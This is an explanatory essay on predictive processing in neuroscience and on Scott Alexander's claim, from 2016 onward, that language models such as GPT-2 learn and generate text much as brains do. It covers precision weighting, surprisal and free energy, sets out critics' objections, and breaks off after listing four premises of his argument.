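# Predictive processing and Scott Alexander's reading of language models

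## Predictive processing and next-word prediction in outline

Predictive processing is a theory that the brain keeps a model of the world, uses it to predict the signals from its senses, and corrects the model when those predictions are wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn by prediction. During training, a program runs them through enormous amounts of text and adjusts them to better predict what comes next. How similar the two are bears on the dispute over whether a language model trained to predict the next word can think or understand anything.

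Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read by people concerned about the risks of AI, holds that predictive processing and next-word prediction have a great deal in common. He wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He took up predictive processing in 2016 and 2017, partly through the philosopher Andy Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty*, and from 2019 he used it to argue that language models do essentially what brains do. He restated the case in February 2026 in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He writes that the brain learns by constantly trying to predict the next "sense-datum", or piece of sensory input, and that this is "a very close (not exact) analogue" of the way an AI learns to predict text. He argues that anyone who dismisses an AI as just a next-token predictor should therefore dismiss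 human beings as next-sense-datum predictors. He grants that brains and AIs use different algorithms and that some of the differences might be important.

### Predictions down, errors up

The idea comes partly from engineering. In a video of a newsreader at a desk, each frame is nearly identical to the one before, so a transmitter can save bandwidth by sending only the changes. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, trace how neuroscientists applied this method to the retina in 1982 and then, with a proposal by David Mumford in 1992, to the whole cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small working network on Mumford's principles, and from 2003 Karl Friston recast the approach as a form of statistical inference. This line of work is called predictive coding, and it makes specific claims about what neural circuits send to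 one another. Predictive processing is the broader theory that perception, learning and action all work by predicting sensory input and reducing the error. Alexander uses the two names interchangeably.

The proposed circuit is a hierarchy. Suppose someone sees an animal behind a picket fence, and a pattern of activity high in their visual system represents a dog. Connections running downward turn that pattern into predictions about ears, legs and tails at the level below, which in turn sends predictions about edges and patches of colour to the level beneath it. At the bottom, the predictions are compared with signals from the eyes. Any difference, called prediction error, travels up and changes the activity of the level above until prediction and signal fit better. If the ears are too pointed and the tail too thick for a dog, the errors continue until the pattern for "fox" replaces the one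 for "dog". An internal model that can produce the expected data in this way is called a generative model.

Millidge and colleagues point out that in the strict version of the theory, only prediction errors travel up the hierarchy, not the raw sensory signal. Alexander's summary in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) is looser. It describes a stream of sense data moving up and meeting a stream of predictions at every level.

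The same errors drive both perception and learning. In perception, they quickly change the firing of neurons, and the brain settles on a fox. Learning takes much longer, as they change the strengths of the connections between neurons, so the next fox produces less error. An organism can also reduce error by moving its body until the input fits the prediction, an extension of the theory called active inference.

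In the simplest of these models, "prediction" refers to the present, not the future. When a network receives a still photograph, its upper levels approximate the activity of its lower levels at that same moment. Versions for moving input do predict future input. Friston's adds estimates of how fast each quantity is changing, and of how fast that rate is itself changing. Alexander's talk of the *next* sense-datum fits these versions, and his comparison with text prediction depends on them.

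### One update in numbers

Predictive processing weights each prediction error by its precision, the confidence given to a signal or a prediction. Formally, precision is the inverse of the variance, so a variance of one quarter gives a precision of 4. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, explains the weighting with a simple animal that has to judge the size of a piece of food from the light reaching its one receptor. The animal must combine a noisy observation with an expectation from past meals. Bogacz makes the light depend on the square of the size, but the arithmetic is simpler if the observation measures the size directly.

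Say the animal expects 20 millimetres, with precision 4, and observes 26, with precision 1. The prediction error is 6. The estimate moves towards the observation by the observation's share of the total precision, which is one fifth:

20 + (1 ÷ 5) × 6 = 21.2

Now swap the precisions, so that the expectation is vague and the observation sharp. The share becomes four fifths:

20 + (4 ÷ 5) × 6 = 24.8

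Bogacz's network reaches this estimate without any neuron having to carry out the division. Two opposing pulls move the estimate, one towards the expectation and one towards the observation, each equal to the distance times the precision. The estimate stops moving at 21.2, where the pull back towards 20 (4 × 1.2) equals the pull towards 26 (1 × 4.8). In Bogacz's own example, light intensity is the square of food size. With an expected size of 3, an observed light of 2 and equal precisions, the estimate settles at about 1.6. That is close to the 1.4 that the light alone would suggest, because food of size 3 should have reflected light of 9.

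Much of the theory's explanatory range comes from precision, which lets one rule cover both seeing in daylight, where the signals dominate, and guessing at shapes in fog, where expectations do. Several theorists also identify attention with increasing the precision of chosen signals. But precision is among the least settled parts of the theory. Millidge and colleagues observe that a strobe light and a steady patch of bright, out-of-place colour both attract attention, though the first input varies a great deal and the second hardly at all. Attention also shifts quickly, whereas precision is modelled mathematically as something that changes slowly, like the strength of a connection. They write that it remains "quite uncertain" what precision amounts to in a real brain.

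### Guessing the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-2, introduced by Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given any stretch of text, a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to one. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". A good model puts most of its probability on "Berlin" and very little on each of the thousands of alternatives.

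The training text already contains the correct answer to each prediction, which is the next token. For each token, the training program computes a penalty, or loss, equal to the token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits, and if an adjustment raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit. A token given one chance in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits. A model that had learned nothing, and spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, would have a loss of about 15.6 bits for every token.

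Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to the error, gives the direction to nudge each weight to slightly reduce the loss on that text. The program then nudges the weights and moves on to more text.

Surprisals have the convenient property that they add up. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

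p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits. These add up to 6 bits, the surprisal of a passage with a probability of 1 in 64. Lowering the average surprisal per token therefore makes the training text as a whole more probable under the model. Researchers also use surprisal to score finished models. In one test that Radford and colleagues used, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which a human reader needs at least 50 tokens of context to get right. The best earlier system's score was equivalent to a surprisal of 6.6 bits for that word, and GPT-2's was equivalent to 3.1 bits.

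To write text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Commercial chatbots are trained further after the predictive stage, as Alexander acknowledges in his post. They are fine-tuned on chosen examples and trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights based on people's ratings of answers.

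### Surprisal in both accounts

Surprisal also appears in the brain theory. Bogacz describes learning as a search for the parameters that make the animal's observations "least surprising", that is, the ones that give the highest probability to what the animal perceives. Prediction error is the distance between forecast and observation, 6 millimetres in the example, while surprisal measures how improbable the observation was. For the bell-shaped distributions that these models assume, surprisal is half the precision times the square of the error, plus a term that depends only on the precision. With a forecast of 20, a precision of 1 and an observation of 26, the error term is ½ × 1 × 36 = 18 in units of the natural logarithm, or about 26 bits. With a precision of 4, the same error gives 72. A mistake therefore produces more surprisal when the forecast was confident, as it does when a language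 model has given nearly all its probability to the wrong word.

Both accounts describe a system that learns from a stream of unlabeled input, and both measure its progress by the same quantity. This makes the comparison tempting, and both Alexander and some neuroscientists make it. Millidge and colleagues cite the success of GPT-style training as support for the idea that predicting input is enough to build rich representations of the world.

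The match is imperfect even here. A language model can compute its surprisal directly, because it only has to make 50,257 numbers sum to one. A brain would have to sum over every possible cause of its input, an integral that Bogacz thinks a simple biological system would struggle to calculate. The theory says the brain instead minimizes free energy, which *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* describes as an upper bound on surprisal.

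A more general reason for caution is that anything that outputs probabilities can be scored by surprisal, however it works. For example, a table of how often each word follows each other word in a library has the lowest possible average surprisal on that library of all predictors that look back only one word, and someone could compile it just by counting. Nobody would think that the table works like GPT-2, let alone like a brain. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have a similar worry. Many of them correlate the surprisal that a language model assigns to words with the difficulty that readers have with those words, and *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) asks whether the growing number of such correlations has improved anyone's understanding of what readers do.

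### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

The claim that brains and language models run on the same mechanism can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Comparing brains to language models may mean that they share a training objective, the quantity that learning increases or decreases. This is the plainest reading of Alexander's 2026 post, which describes synapses changing towards whatever form would have predicted the next sense-datum most efficiently. Supporting this claim would require showing that the cortex learns by reducing its errors in predicting incoming signals, and that this accounts for most of what it learns.

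An objective does not specify how the weights change. The clerk's counting and GPT-2's backpropagation serve the same objective by very different methods. Saying that two systems share a learning rule is therefore a separate and stronger claim, and predictive coding and language-model training appear to use different rules. Millidge and colleagues contrast ordinary artificial networks, which have a single loss at the output, with predictive coding, which computes errors at every level. These errors let each connection change based on nearby activity. Bogacz treats that kind of locality as a requirement for any biologically plausible model.

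A third possibility is that the finished systems contain similar internal representations, however those arose. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists three computations that brains and language models share: they predict the next word before it arrives, register surprise when it does, and represent words in context. The paper also cites a warning from Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth that the features of a language model which help to predict brain activity may be a by-product of next-word training, and so not evidence for predictive coding in the brain. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tested a related idea, that models match brains because both predict words. If so, the match should fail for words that nobody could have predicted. The match was weaker for the most surprising quarter of words, but the researchers concluded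 that predictability alone could not explain it. Brains and models may also predict words in different ways. Language models now predict the next word much more accurately than people do, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that they model human readers poorly partly because they have better memory, both for their training text and for the words just before.

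Prediction may or may not serve the same purpose in brains and language models. Millidge and colleagues raise the possibility that evolution has fixed the precision of hunger and pain signals at a very high value, so that an organism cannot learn to discount them. An animal that predicts a full stomach then has to find food. During predictive training, a language model has no such stakes and cannot influence what comes next, because the text already exists. Alexander places the difference in the outer process that shapes each system. Evolution optimised people for survival and reproduction, and companies optimise AIs for profit, but in both, prediction is the inner process that does the learning. He may well be right to place it there, but that does not settle whether a predictor that can move, eat and get hurt comes to think in the same way as one that only reads.

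## What Alexander took from the brain theory, 2016 to 2018

Alexander came to predictive processing through psychiatry. In his September 2016 post *It's Bayes All The Way Up* (reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2016), he tried to explain psychosis, autism and the effects of several drugs as failures in how the brain combines what it expects with what it senses. He labeled the post "Very speculative" and warned that he was not a neuroscientist.

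The Bayes of the title is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Alexander's example is a noise like a lion's roar outside a quiet suburban house. If the odds of a lion being nearby are one in a million, and such a noise is a thousand times more likely with a lion around than without one, multiplying the two gives new odds of about one in a thousand. The listener should take the idea of a lion more seriously than before, but still think the neighbour's machinery is the more probable source. Bogacz's animal follows the same rule when it judges the size of its food.

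To explain psychosis, Alexander relied on a 2009 paper by Philip Corlett, Chris Frith and Paul Fletcher, who treat perception as a process of matching top-down predictions with bottom-up signals. They propose that predictions depend on one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate (NMDA), that incoming signals depend on another (AMPA), and that dopamine carries prediction error and perhaps the certainty attached to it. Ketamine strengthens the signals and weakens the predictions. An ordinary newspaper story can then fail to match any expectation and seem hugely important, which may be how it feels to believe that a headline contains a secret message. LSD, on this account, strengthens both signals and predictions, so the brain has more noise to explain and a stronger tendency to find patterns in it, which leads to hallucination.

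He drew on a 2014 paper by Rebecca Lawson, Geraint Rees and Friston to explain autism. They propose that autistic people's expectations are too precise. Most people's brains predict the feel of a shirt loosely enough that small shifts of the cloth count as a match. If the prediction is very precise, each shift registers as an error and draws attention.

Alexander ended the post with objections to the theory. He asked why delusions last if psychosis comes from weak expectations. A man who decides that the FBI is after him will soon believe his psychiatrist is part of the plot, which looks like a very strong expectation. Alexander also could not see why a prediction error should feel like an itch to an autistic person and like a message from God to a psychotic one. He guessed that the theory would end up "hopelessly bogged down in complexity", as most things in psychiatry do.

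### The review of *Surfing Uncertainty*

Alexander's doubts had receded a year later, in September 2017, when he reviewed Clark's book on Slate Star Codex and called predictive processing "a real unifying framework theory like Darwin's or Einstein's". He used it to explain a dozen things, including attention, the placebo effect and why people cannot tickle themselves. He also said his review was poor because he had "only partly understood" the book, and joked that a psychiatrist who finds a theory that explains everything should check himself into hospital.

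Most of these explanations came after the fact. Alexander thought that someone who knew the theory could have predicted which priming findings would hold up. Priming is the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. For example, people who have just seen the word "doctor" recognise a blurred "nurse" faster. That finding is solid, while claims that subtle cues change people's social behaviour have held up poorly. But he admitted that his confidence might be "total retrodictive cheating". He was wrong to think that Clark's book was the only one on the subject. Wiese and Metzinger recommend both it and Jakob Hohwy's 2013 book in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*.

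Clark is more modest in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). He presents prediction as one clue among many to how matter can think, and describes his account as a "mid-level organizational sketch" that leaves open a great deal about the neurons. He also thinks the broad vision of the brain as a prediction engine could still hold even if the more specific theory of predictive coding turned out to be wrong in many details.

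### Learning without a teacher

Alexander thought the theory explained, among other things, how people learn so much when nobody tells them whether they are right. Following Clark, he proposed that the brain builds models that generate sense data, keeps the ones whose output matches what the senses receive, and discards the rest.

Clark contrasts this with an older kind of artificial neural network, which learned by backpropagation from examples that someone had labelled with the right answers. Labelled examples were scarce. Learning by predicting the next input, as language models do, requires no labels. Clark calls this self-supervised learning. Good predictions seem to require knowledge of the world that the learner lacks, but Clark replies that prediction and knowledge can improve together. For example, knowing grammar helps a listener predict the next word of a sentence, and trying to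 predict the next word is a good way to learn grammar. Alexander's review omits this example, though few passages in the book, which came out three years before GPT-2, are closer to the comparison he would later make.

To show why prediction might lead to understanding, Clark describes a computer program that the philosopher Daniel Dennett devised for geology students who had been copying their homework. Students have to reproduce a drawing of rock layers, but they can't draw lines. They can only turn knobs that deposit sediment, erode it, fracture it or push lava through it. To turn the right knobs in the right order, a student must know something about how rocks form. In the theory's terms, that student has a generative model. Clark then imagines a version of the program with no student, which learns the geological causes on its own by trying to generate the drawings.

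The second version is much harder to be sure about. Dennett's program prevents tracing by requiring every mark on the screen to come from a geological process. A learner that can choose its own method might reproduce the drawings in a way that has little to do with geology. Clark answers that good models make better predictions, so small improvements in prediction should gradually lead the learner to the real causes. That seems plausible for a brain that meets the same objects in many different conditions, but the homework example does not establish it.

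### A nearly blank slate

If a brain can learn this much from prediction, it might need to know very little at birth. Alexander wrote that the theory is compatible with a slate that is "pretty fricking blank". He took from Clark the term hyperprior, meaning a very general assumption about the world that other beliefs depend on. One hyperprior is that objects still exist when nobody is looking at them. Another is that the senses all respond to the same world, so the stereo a person sees may be the source of the music they hear. Clark allows that some hyperpriors may be innate but thinks a brain could learn them through prediction. An infant who repeatedly sees an object break just as its sound stops would predict better by connecting sight and hearing.

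Alexander cited research on an old philosophical question, whether a person blind from birth who gained sight would recognise by eye a cube they knew by touch. The patients did not make the connection at once, and he counted this as evidence for learned hyperpriors. The evidence is weak, because someone who has never seen anything may at first be unable to pick out shapes by eye at all, and would then fail the test even if the link between the senses were innate.

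In Slate Star Codex's *How Do We Get Breasts Out Of Bayes Theorem?*, Alexander asked how evolution could give men an inborn attraction to breasts if every brain has to learn its concepts from experience. Genes could plausibly affect how well a brain calculates or how much weight it gives to emotion, but it is harder to see how they could target the neurons that will later represent "breast" and connect them to desire. He also doubted that evolution would use many of its roughly 20,000 genes for this. Yet animals clearly have instincts. Newly hatched gulls demand food from anything with a red dot, which adult gulls have on their beaks. Alexander suggested that a red dot may be simple enough for genes to specify, while "mother" is too complex. He labelled the post an expression of confusion.

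The argument from the number of genes is weaker than the rest. One reader, Loris, pointed out that the genome has about three billion base pairs, each storing two bits, or about 700 megabytes in total. Only 1 or 2 per cent of that codes for proteins, but even that is several megabytes. The harder problem is how any of it could refer to a concept the brain has not yet formed, and a larger genome would not solve that.

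The blank slate matters to the later comparison because a language model also begins training with random weights and no concepts. If a brain must inherit a lot before it can learn anything by prediction, its success is weaker evidence of what prediction could do for a machine.

### Controlled hallucination and dreams

Alexander wrote that, according to the theory, people experience their own predictions, constrained by their senses. He used the popular phrase "controlled hallucination" for this. His favourite demonstration is a sign that reads "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME", in which most readers miss the second "the". He also recognised that nobody would overlook fifty copies of the word, so expectations normally influence the senses without overriding them.

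Clark likes the phrase less, calling it catchy but "potentially a little distortive". A later section of his book is titled "Hallucination as Uncontrolled Perception", which makes perception the normal case and hallucination the failure. He retells a story about the polar explorer Roald Amundsen, who thought he saw a man on the horizon in a whiteout, walked towards him, and found a dog turd three feet away. Because Amundsen believed he was looking into the distance, a man may have been the best available guess, and he corrected it within a few steps as he got more evidence.

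A brain that generates its own version of its sensory input can also do so without the input. Alexander asked readers to imagine a meteor hitting a house. Most people can do this easily, and the meteor they imagine doesn't bounce off like a basketball. He inferred that imagination uses the same machinery as sight. Dreams would then be that machinery running with almost nothing to constrain it, though someone in a cold bedroom may still dream of the North Pole. He had already written in the 2016 post that the machinery that produces dreams from no input also produces waking perception from very limited input.

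Neither post gives experimental evidence about dreams, but engineers had built something similar. Clark describes the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995. Their network has one set of connections for recognising the causes of its input and another for generating input from causes. In the waking phase, the recognition connections infer causes from real data, and the generating connections learn to reproduce the data from those causes. In the sleeping phase, the generating connections produce made-up data, or "fantasy". The causes of this data are known, so the recognition connections can learn to recover them. Both sets of connections start out random, and each trains the other. The algorithm shows that one system can learn both to interpret data and to invent it, though not that people dream for this reason. Alexander would look for the same ability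 in GPT-2 in 2019.

### The third of the book that he skipped

About a third of *Surfing Uncertainty* deals with movement. Alexander wrote that this part "mostly didn't seem that interesting" to him, and he covered it in a few paragraphs on active inference. He had even less patience with Clark's emphasis on the body. He thought the theory was a poor match for embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and acting in an environment, and that Clark had spent a hundred pages pretending otherwise.

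Alexander returned to movement the next day, in Slate Star Codex's *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*. He was helped by an older theory from Will Powers, who held in the 1970s that people act to control what they perceive, much as a thermostat acts to control the temperature it measures. Alexander noted that in both theories, upper levels set what the lower levels should be sensing, and the lower levels bring it about. He concluded that Powers had anticipated predictive processing. His opinion of the embodiment chapters did not improve, and in a comment under the post he complained that part of Clark's reply to one objection was repeating the word "embodiment" like a mantra.

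Alexander treated movement as a side topic, which left him with the version of the theory that most resembles a program predicting text. Clark would say that he had kept the wrong part. Clark calls passive perception, in which a brain simply predicts what arrives, the "simple but unrealistic" case, and he introduces it to add that action "changes everything". An animal moves its eyes, head and hands, and so chooses much of what it will have to predict. Alexander has some support on the narrower question of whether the theory fits the embodied school of thought about the mind. Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, argues that predictive processing cannot unite rival schools as long as Clark gives it a "cognitivist" reading, in which the mind works by processing internal representations. But the theory may still need a body to work, even if it fits the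 embodied school badly.

### From perception to thought

Sarah Constantin commented on the review that the theory, as Alexander had presented it, covered little beyond the senses and movement. She said it left out logic, emotion and the way people define categories. Alexander agreed that the book focused on the senses and movement, but replied that "we probably use the same machinery for cognition and reasoning".

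Alexander gave two reasons. The first was that schizophrenia, which he had just explained as a disorder of prediction, also produces bizarre errors of reasoning. The second was that autistic people, who on this theory rely more on incoming evidence than on expectations, seemed to him to trust explicit argument over social consensus. He said he would need to justify the second reason later. Neither reason is strong. A disease can disturb two systems that work quite differently if both depend on the same chemicals, and trusting an argument over social consensus is not much like noticing a sensation such as a scratchy shirt.

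Alexander's review lists things the brain uses to predict sense data, from the fact that solid objects cannot pass through each other to E = mc². He wrote that knowing the capital of France helps a person predict what is on the back of a geography flashcard. That is true, and a language model benefits from knowing the capital of Germany in the same way. But the flashcard example explains only why a predictor would store a fact, not how it would use facts to work through a proof or notice that two beliefs conflict.

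Clark also claimed that the theory covers reasoning, which his preface lists with perception, imagination, understanding and action as parts of one "cognitive package deal". But he explains reasoning differently. In his account, a creature that can imagine can try out actions in its head before taking them, and humans extend this ability with words, diagrams and one another's help. This account builds on the chapters that bored Alexander.

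By March 2018, when Alexander wrote about Friston's free energy on Slate Star Codex, his summary of the theory covered thought as well as perception. He was even less sure of himself on this subject, which he said he was "not at all the right person" to explain. He took comfort from a journal club at Columbia University, where fifteen brain-imaging researchers had spent an hour and a half on one of Friston's papers without understanding it.

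Alexander thought free energy was hard to understand partly because Friston uses the term for several different things. It can be a quantity in one practical method for approximating Bayes' theorem, but minimizing it can also mean approximating Bayes by any method. Friston also makes it the basis of motivation, so that every human drive is fundamentally a drive to reduce uncertainty. Alexander found that hard to believe, because people will go to great lengths to find out what a relationship with someone attractive would be like but make almost no effort to learn the middle letter of the Bible. Finally, free energy can describe how living things stay alive, for example by keeping to the few combinations of temperature and heart rate that they can survive.

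Alexander's best summary was that perceiving, thinking, acting and keeping the body stable are all one process of making models and reality agree. He added "Or something" and asked his readers for help. He also quoted Friston as saying that the free energy principle, unlike predictive coding, cannot be falsified. If no observation could count against the principle, then being able to describe thinking in its terms is no evidence that the brain thinks with the circuits it uses to see.

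### What reviewers doubted

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Andy Clark Surfing Uncertainty*, thinks that Clark stretches the word "prediction". A belief about the past is not a prediction, though it may lead someone to expect certain evidence. And a person who gives a tossed coin equal chances of heads and tails has hardly predicted how it will land. Clark does warn readers that he means automatic, unconscious, probabilistic guessing. The coin example doesn't undermine Alexander's comparison either, because a language model also "predicts" by assigning probabilities to the possibilities. Holton's distinction between a belief and the predictions that follow from it is more useful, because it also applies to language models, whose output is a prediction even though whatever produces it need not be one.

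Holton also notes that perception does not come in degrees. When an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other, people see the house, then the face, then the house again. We might expect a system that only worked out the odds to produce half of each. Clark can reply that the brain has a hyperprior, an assumption that the world is always in one definite state. That would explain the switching, but without independent evidence for a hyperprior, a defender of the theory could invent one for every awkward fact.

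Holton's broadest complaint is that evolution produces messy creatures, in which several systems may share a job and one system may do several, so it would be surprising if all cognition worked by a single method. Clark largely agrees on this point, writing that prediction is "not the only instrument in the brain's cognitive toolkit". The concession does little to weaken his position, but it means Alexander's guess about reasoning needs its own evidence.

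Buskell's review for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, *Andy Clark's Surfing Uncertainty* (2017), is warmer. Buskell calls the book "truly important" but finds in it three different accounts of what moving up the brain's hierarchy means. Higher levels may cover longer stretches of time and larger regions of space, they may capture the gist of a situation, such as a birthday party, or they may hold the hyperpriors. These accounts can give different answers, since a melody takes longer than a note without being more of a gist, and a hyperprior such as the assumption that objects persist has no particular duration. Buskell grants that the accounts may overlap and considers the problem small. It is larger for anyone who wants to match the brain's levels to the layers of a language model, because they first have to decide which hierarchy they mean.

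A blogger who writes as lsusr complained in *[Book Review] Surfing Uncertainty* that Clark never says exactly what "prediction error" is in measurable terms. Finding no equations on Wikipedia's page about predictive coding, lsusr suspected that no exact definition existed. That suspicion was wrong. The definition appears in the technical papers, including Bogacz's, and Clark gives Bayes' theorem and free energy an appendix each. Under Alexander's post on Powers, a Slate Star Codex commenter named Eli also supplied an equation, saying that what Clark calls prediction error is better known as variational free energy:

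free energy = surprisal + divergence

The divergence, which is never less than zero, is the distance between the brain's current guess about the causes of its input and the answer that Bayes' theorem would give. Suppose that foxes and dogs pass a fence equally often, and that 80 per cent of the foxes and 20 per cent of the dogs have pointed ears. Half of the animals then have pointed ears, so seeing a pair carries a surprisal of 1 bit, and Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.8 that the animal is a fox. A brain that is still evenly split between fox and dog has a divergence of about 0.32 bits and a free energy of about 1.32 bits. As its guess moves to 0.8, the divergence falls to zero and the free energy to 1 bit. A better guess about this animal cannot lower the free energy further. The brain would need a better model of what passes the fence or, as Eli points out, would have to act and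 change what it sees.

Eli's identification is a little loose, because in Bogacz's model prediction errors are only components of the free energy. The mathematics is still precise enough to program. But lsusr wanted a definition at the level of neurons, and that complaint is still reasonable, because an equation for free energy does not identify the cells that carry the errors or establish that any cells do. Clark deliberately leaves those details to neuroscientists.

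## The 2019 claim that GPT-2 works like the dreaming brain

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published several samples of its writing. Within a week Alexander had written two posts about it. In the first, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* on Slate Star Codex, he claimed that GPT-2 "works the same way as the dreaming brain and is doing the same thing". In the second, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, he answered a machine learning researcher who had read the first post and was unimpressed by GPT-2.

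In one sample, a human wrote an opening sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, an elf and a dwarf from *The Lord of the Rings*, charge at some orcs, and GPT-2 continued the story for a few hundred words. Alexander thought the big picture was "beautiful". Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring all appear, though none of them is in the opening sentence, and the heroes win and make speeches about it. The details, he wrote, "are a mess". Gimli calls somebody else "dwarf", and he is "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". The morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Then the story jumps to Rivendell, where Frodo finds a note on his pillow and there may be two Rings. Alexander concluded that this was a dream sequence, not fan fiction.

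The published samples may make GPT-2 look better than it was. The best-known sample, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, is labeled "10 tries" in OpenAI's announcement, which *GPT-2* (2019), a blogger's post about the model, reproduces. Somebody apparently chose it from ten attempts, and the published samples don't show how often GPT-2 wrote that well.

### From filling in blanks to dreaming

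Alexander began his explanation of the dreaminess with predictive processing and how prediction leads a brain to form concepts. Someone trying to make sense of a chirping noise might arrive at the concept "bird", which also helps to predict whether a winged animal is nearby and whether shooting an arrow at the animal would stop the noise.

He then asked readers to complete "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to ___" and "Luke, I am your ___". Most people think of the missing word before they notice they were asked for it. "I have a little ___" brings a range of words to mind, with "sister" and "problem" among the most likely. When a sentence breaks off into unrelated words such as "asymptote dinosaur phrenoscope", the reader feels a kind of vertigo.

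According to Alexander, GPT-2 does the same thing, and it can write when a program feeds its predictions back to it. In his earlier posts, he described dreams as running with almost no sensory input to correct them. GPT-2 likewise continues from a prompt with nothing to correct it. Alexander suggested that the day's events might serve as a dream's prompt, though he noted that this was not explicit in the paper he was relying on.

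He stressed that GPT-2 is not a Markov chain, a simpler kind of program that guesses the next word from the last one or few. He wrote that it "looks at the entire essay" and forms an idea of where the discussion is going. As evidence he cited a test in which Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66 per cent right, against 19 per cent for earlier language models. Most of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Human readers know that the missing word ends the sentence, whereas GPT-2 received only the text so far. When the researchers filtered out very common words, which rarely end a sentence, its score rose to 63.24 per cent.

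The result supports Alexander on the use of distant context. It also makes the Legolas story stranger. GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, which is more than the whole story, so its input still included Gimli joining the battle when it wrote that he had taken no part in the fighting.

### The careful plagiarist

The researcher who wrote to Alexander called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and returns the resulting slurry. Alexander said he resisted the urge to say the same about the researcher's mother, but thought it would have been true.

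He illustrated the point with a series of plagiarists. A careless one copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and another also rearranges the sentence. The most careful one keeps only the idea and understands it well enough to put it into any words, which nobody calls plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 had done the same with fantasy battles, reading a great many, reducing them to a concept and building a new battle from it. He wrote that people do this too, and that "the difference is how finely we blend it".

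The series jumps at the last plagiarist. The first three need to know only about words and grammar, but the last has to know what mitochondria do. A system could become very good at rewording without learning such facts, and the example gives no reason to think it would learn them.

GPT-2's samples are mixed evidence. The Legolas story seems to draw on a general idea of a battle. But Alexander ended his first post with a passage that GPT-2 wrote when asked to describe itself. The passage describes a step towards language systems "without task-specific training data" and continues, "That is, we are developing" a system with "no explicit rules for producing text". In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin objected that the second sentence does not restate the first. Training data and explicit rules are different things, and a system can have either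 without the other. "That is" fits the passage's style but not its meaning, as one would expect from the third plagiarist.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a system is "just" matching patterns. *Against LLM Reductionism*, which quotes Alexander's retort, points out that some people mean the system has memorized its training text, while others mean it never works out abstract rules or cannot cope with anything new. Alexander and the researcher could agree that GPT-2 and the researcher's mother both match patterns and still disagree about which of the two knows what a battle is.

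A year later, in Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, Alexander summarized the second post as arguing that GPT-2 was a general pattern-recognition program whose input and output happened to be text. By then the programmer Shawn Presser had trained a copy of it on written records of chess games, and Alexander played against it. His amateurish opening happened to resemble the Indian Game, a standard opening. The program made a standard reply that would have worked in a real Indian Game but here put its queen where he could take it. Alexander won, and wrote that he still didn't know how impressed to be.

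### How much came from the brain theory

In the first post, predictive processing gave Alexander a reason to go from saying that GPT-2's writing reads like a dream to saying that GPT-2 works like the dreaming brain. He restated the theory, quoted a paper that Friston co-wrote, and cited his earlier posts for the idea that a predictor can also generate. Someone who had never heard of the theory might have read the Legolas story as a parody or a bad first draft.

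It is harder to show that the theory raised his opinion of what GPT-2 could do. His passages about the plagiarists and the researcher's mother don't rely on prediction errors or hierarchies, and neither does his summary from a year later, so a reader who thought predictive processing was nonsense could accept all of them.

*GPT-2* described the posts as resting on a thesis that "all of intelligence is predictive modelling". Alexander's own claim was weaker. He thought prediction was "a pretty general algorithm", but said "It would be an exaggeration to say this is all the brain does". His account of the nonsense sentence also involves more than ordinary prediction. When the reader's prediction algorithms fail, they "call on higher level functions" to work out what is going on. He may have meant more prediction, higher up the hierarchy. Either way, GPT-2 has nothing extra to call on when its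 predictions fail, because it runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each token, whether or not the text makes sense.

### Four premises

Neither post sets out its argument in steps. The conclusion is that GPT-2 does what a brain does, only less well, and to reach it Alexander needs at least four premises:

1. The cortex learns by predicting its input.
2. It learns in much the same way as an artificial network does in training.
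3. People understand and produce language by this kind of prediction.
4. What GPT-2 lacks, compared with a person, is a matter of degree.

Without the first premise, Alexander loses his best example, human beings. If they didn't come to understand the world through prediction, they aren't evidence that prediction can lead to such an understanding. That would leave only GPT-2, whose muddled stories would have been weak evidence in 2019.

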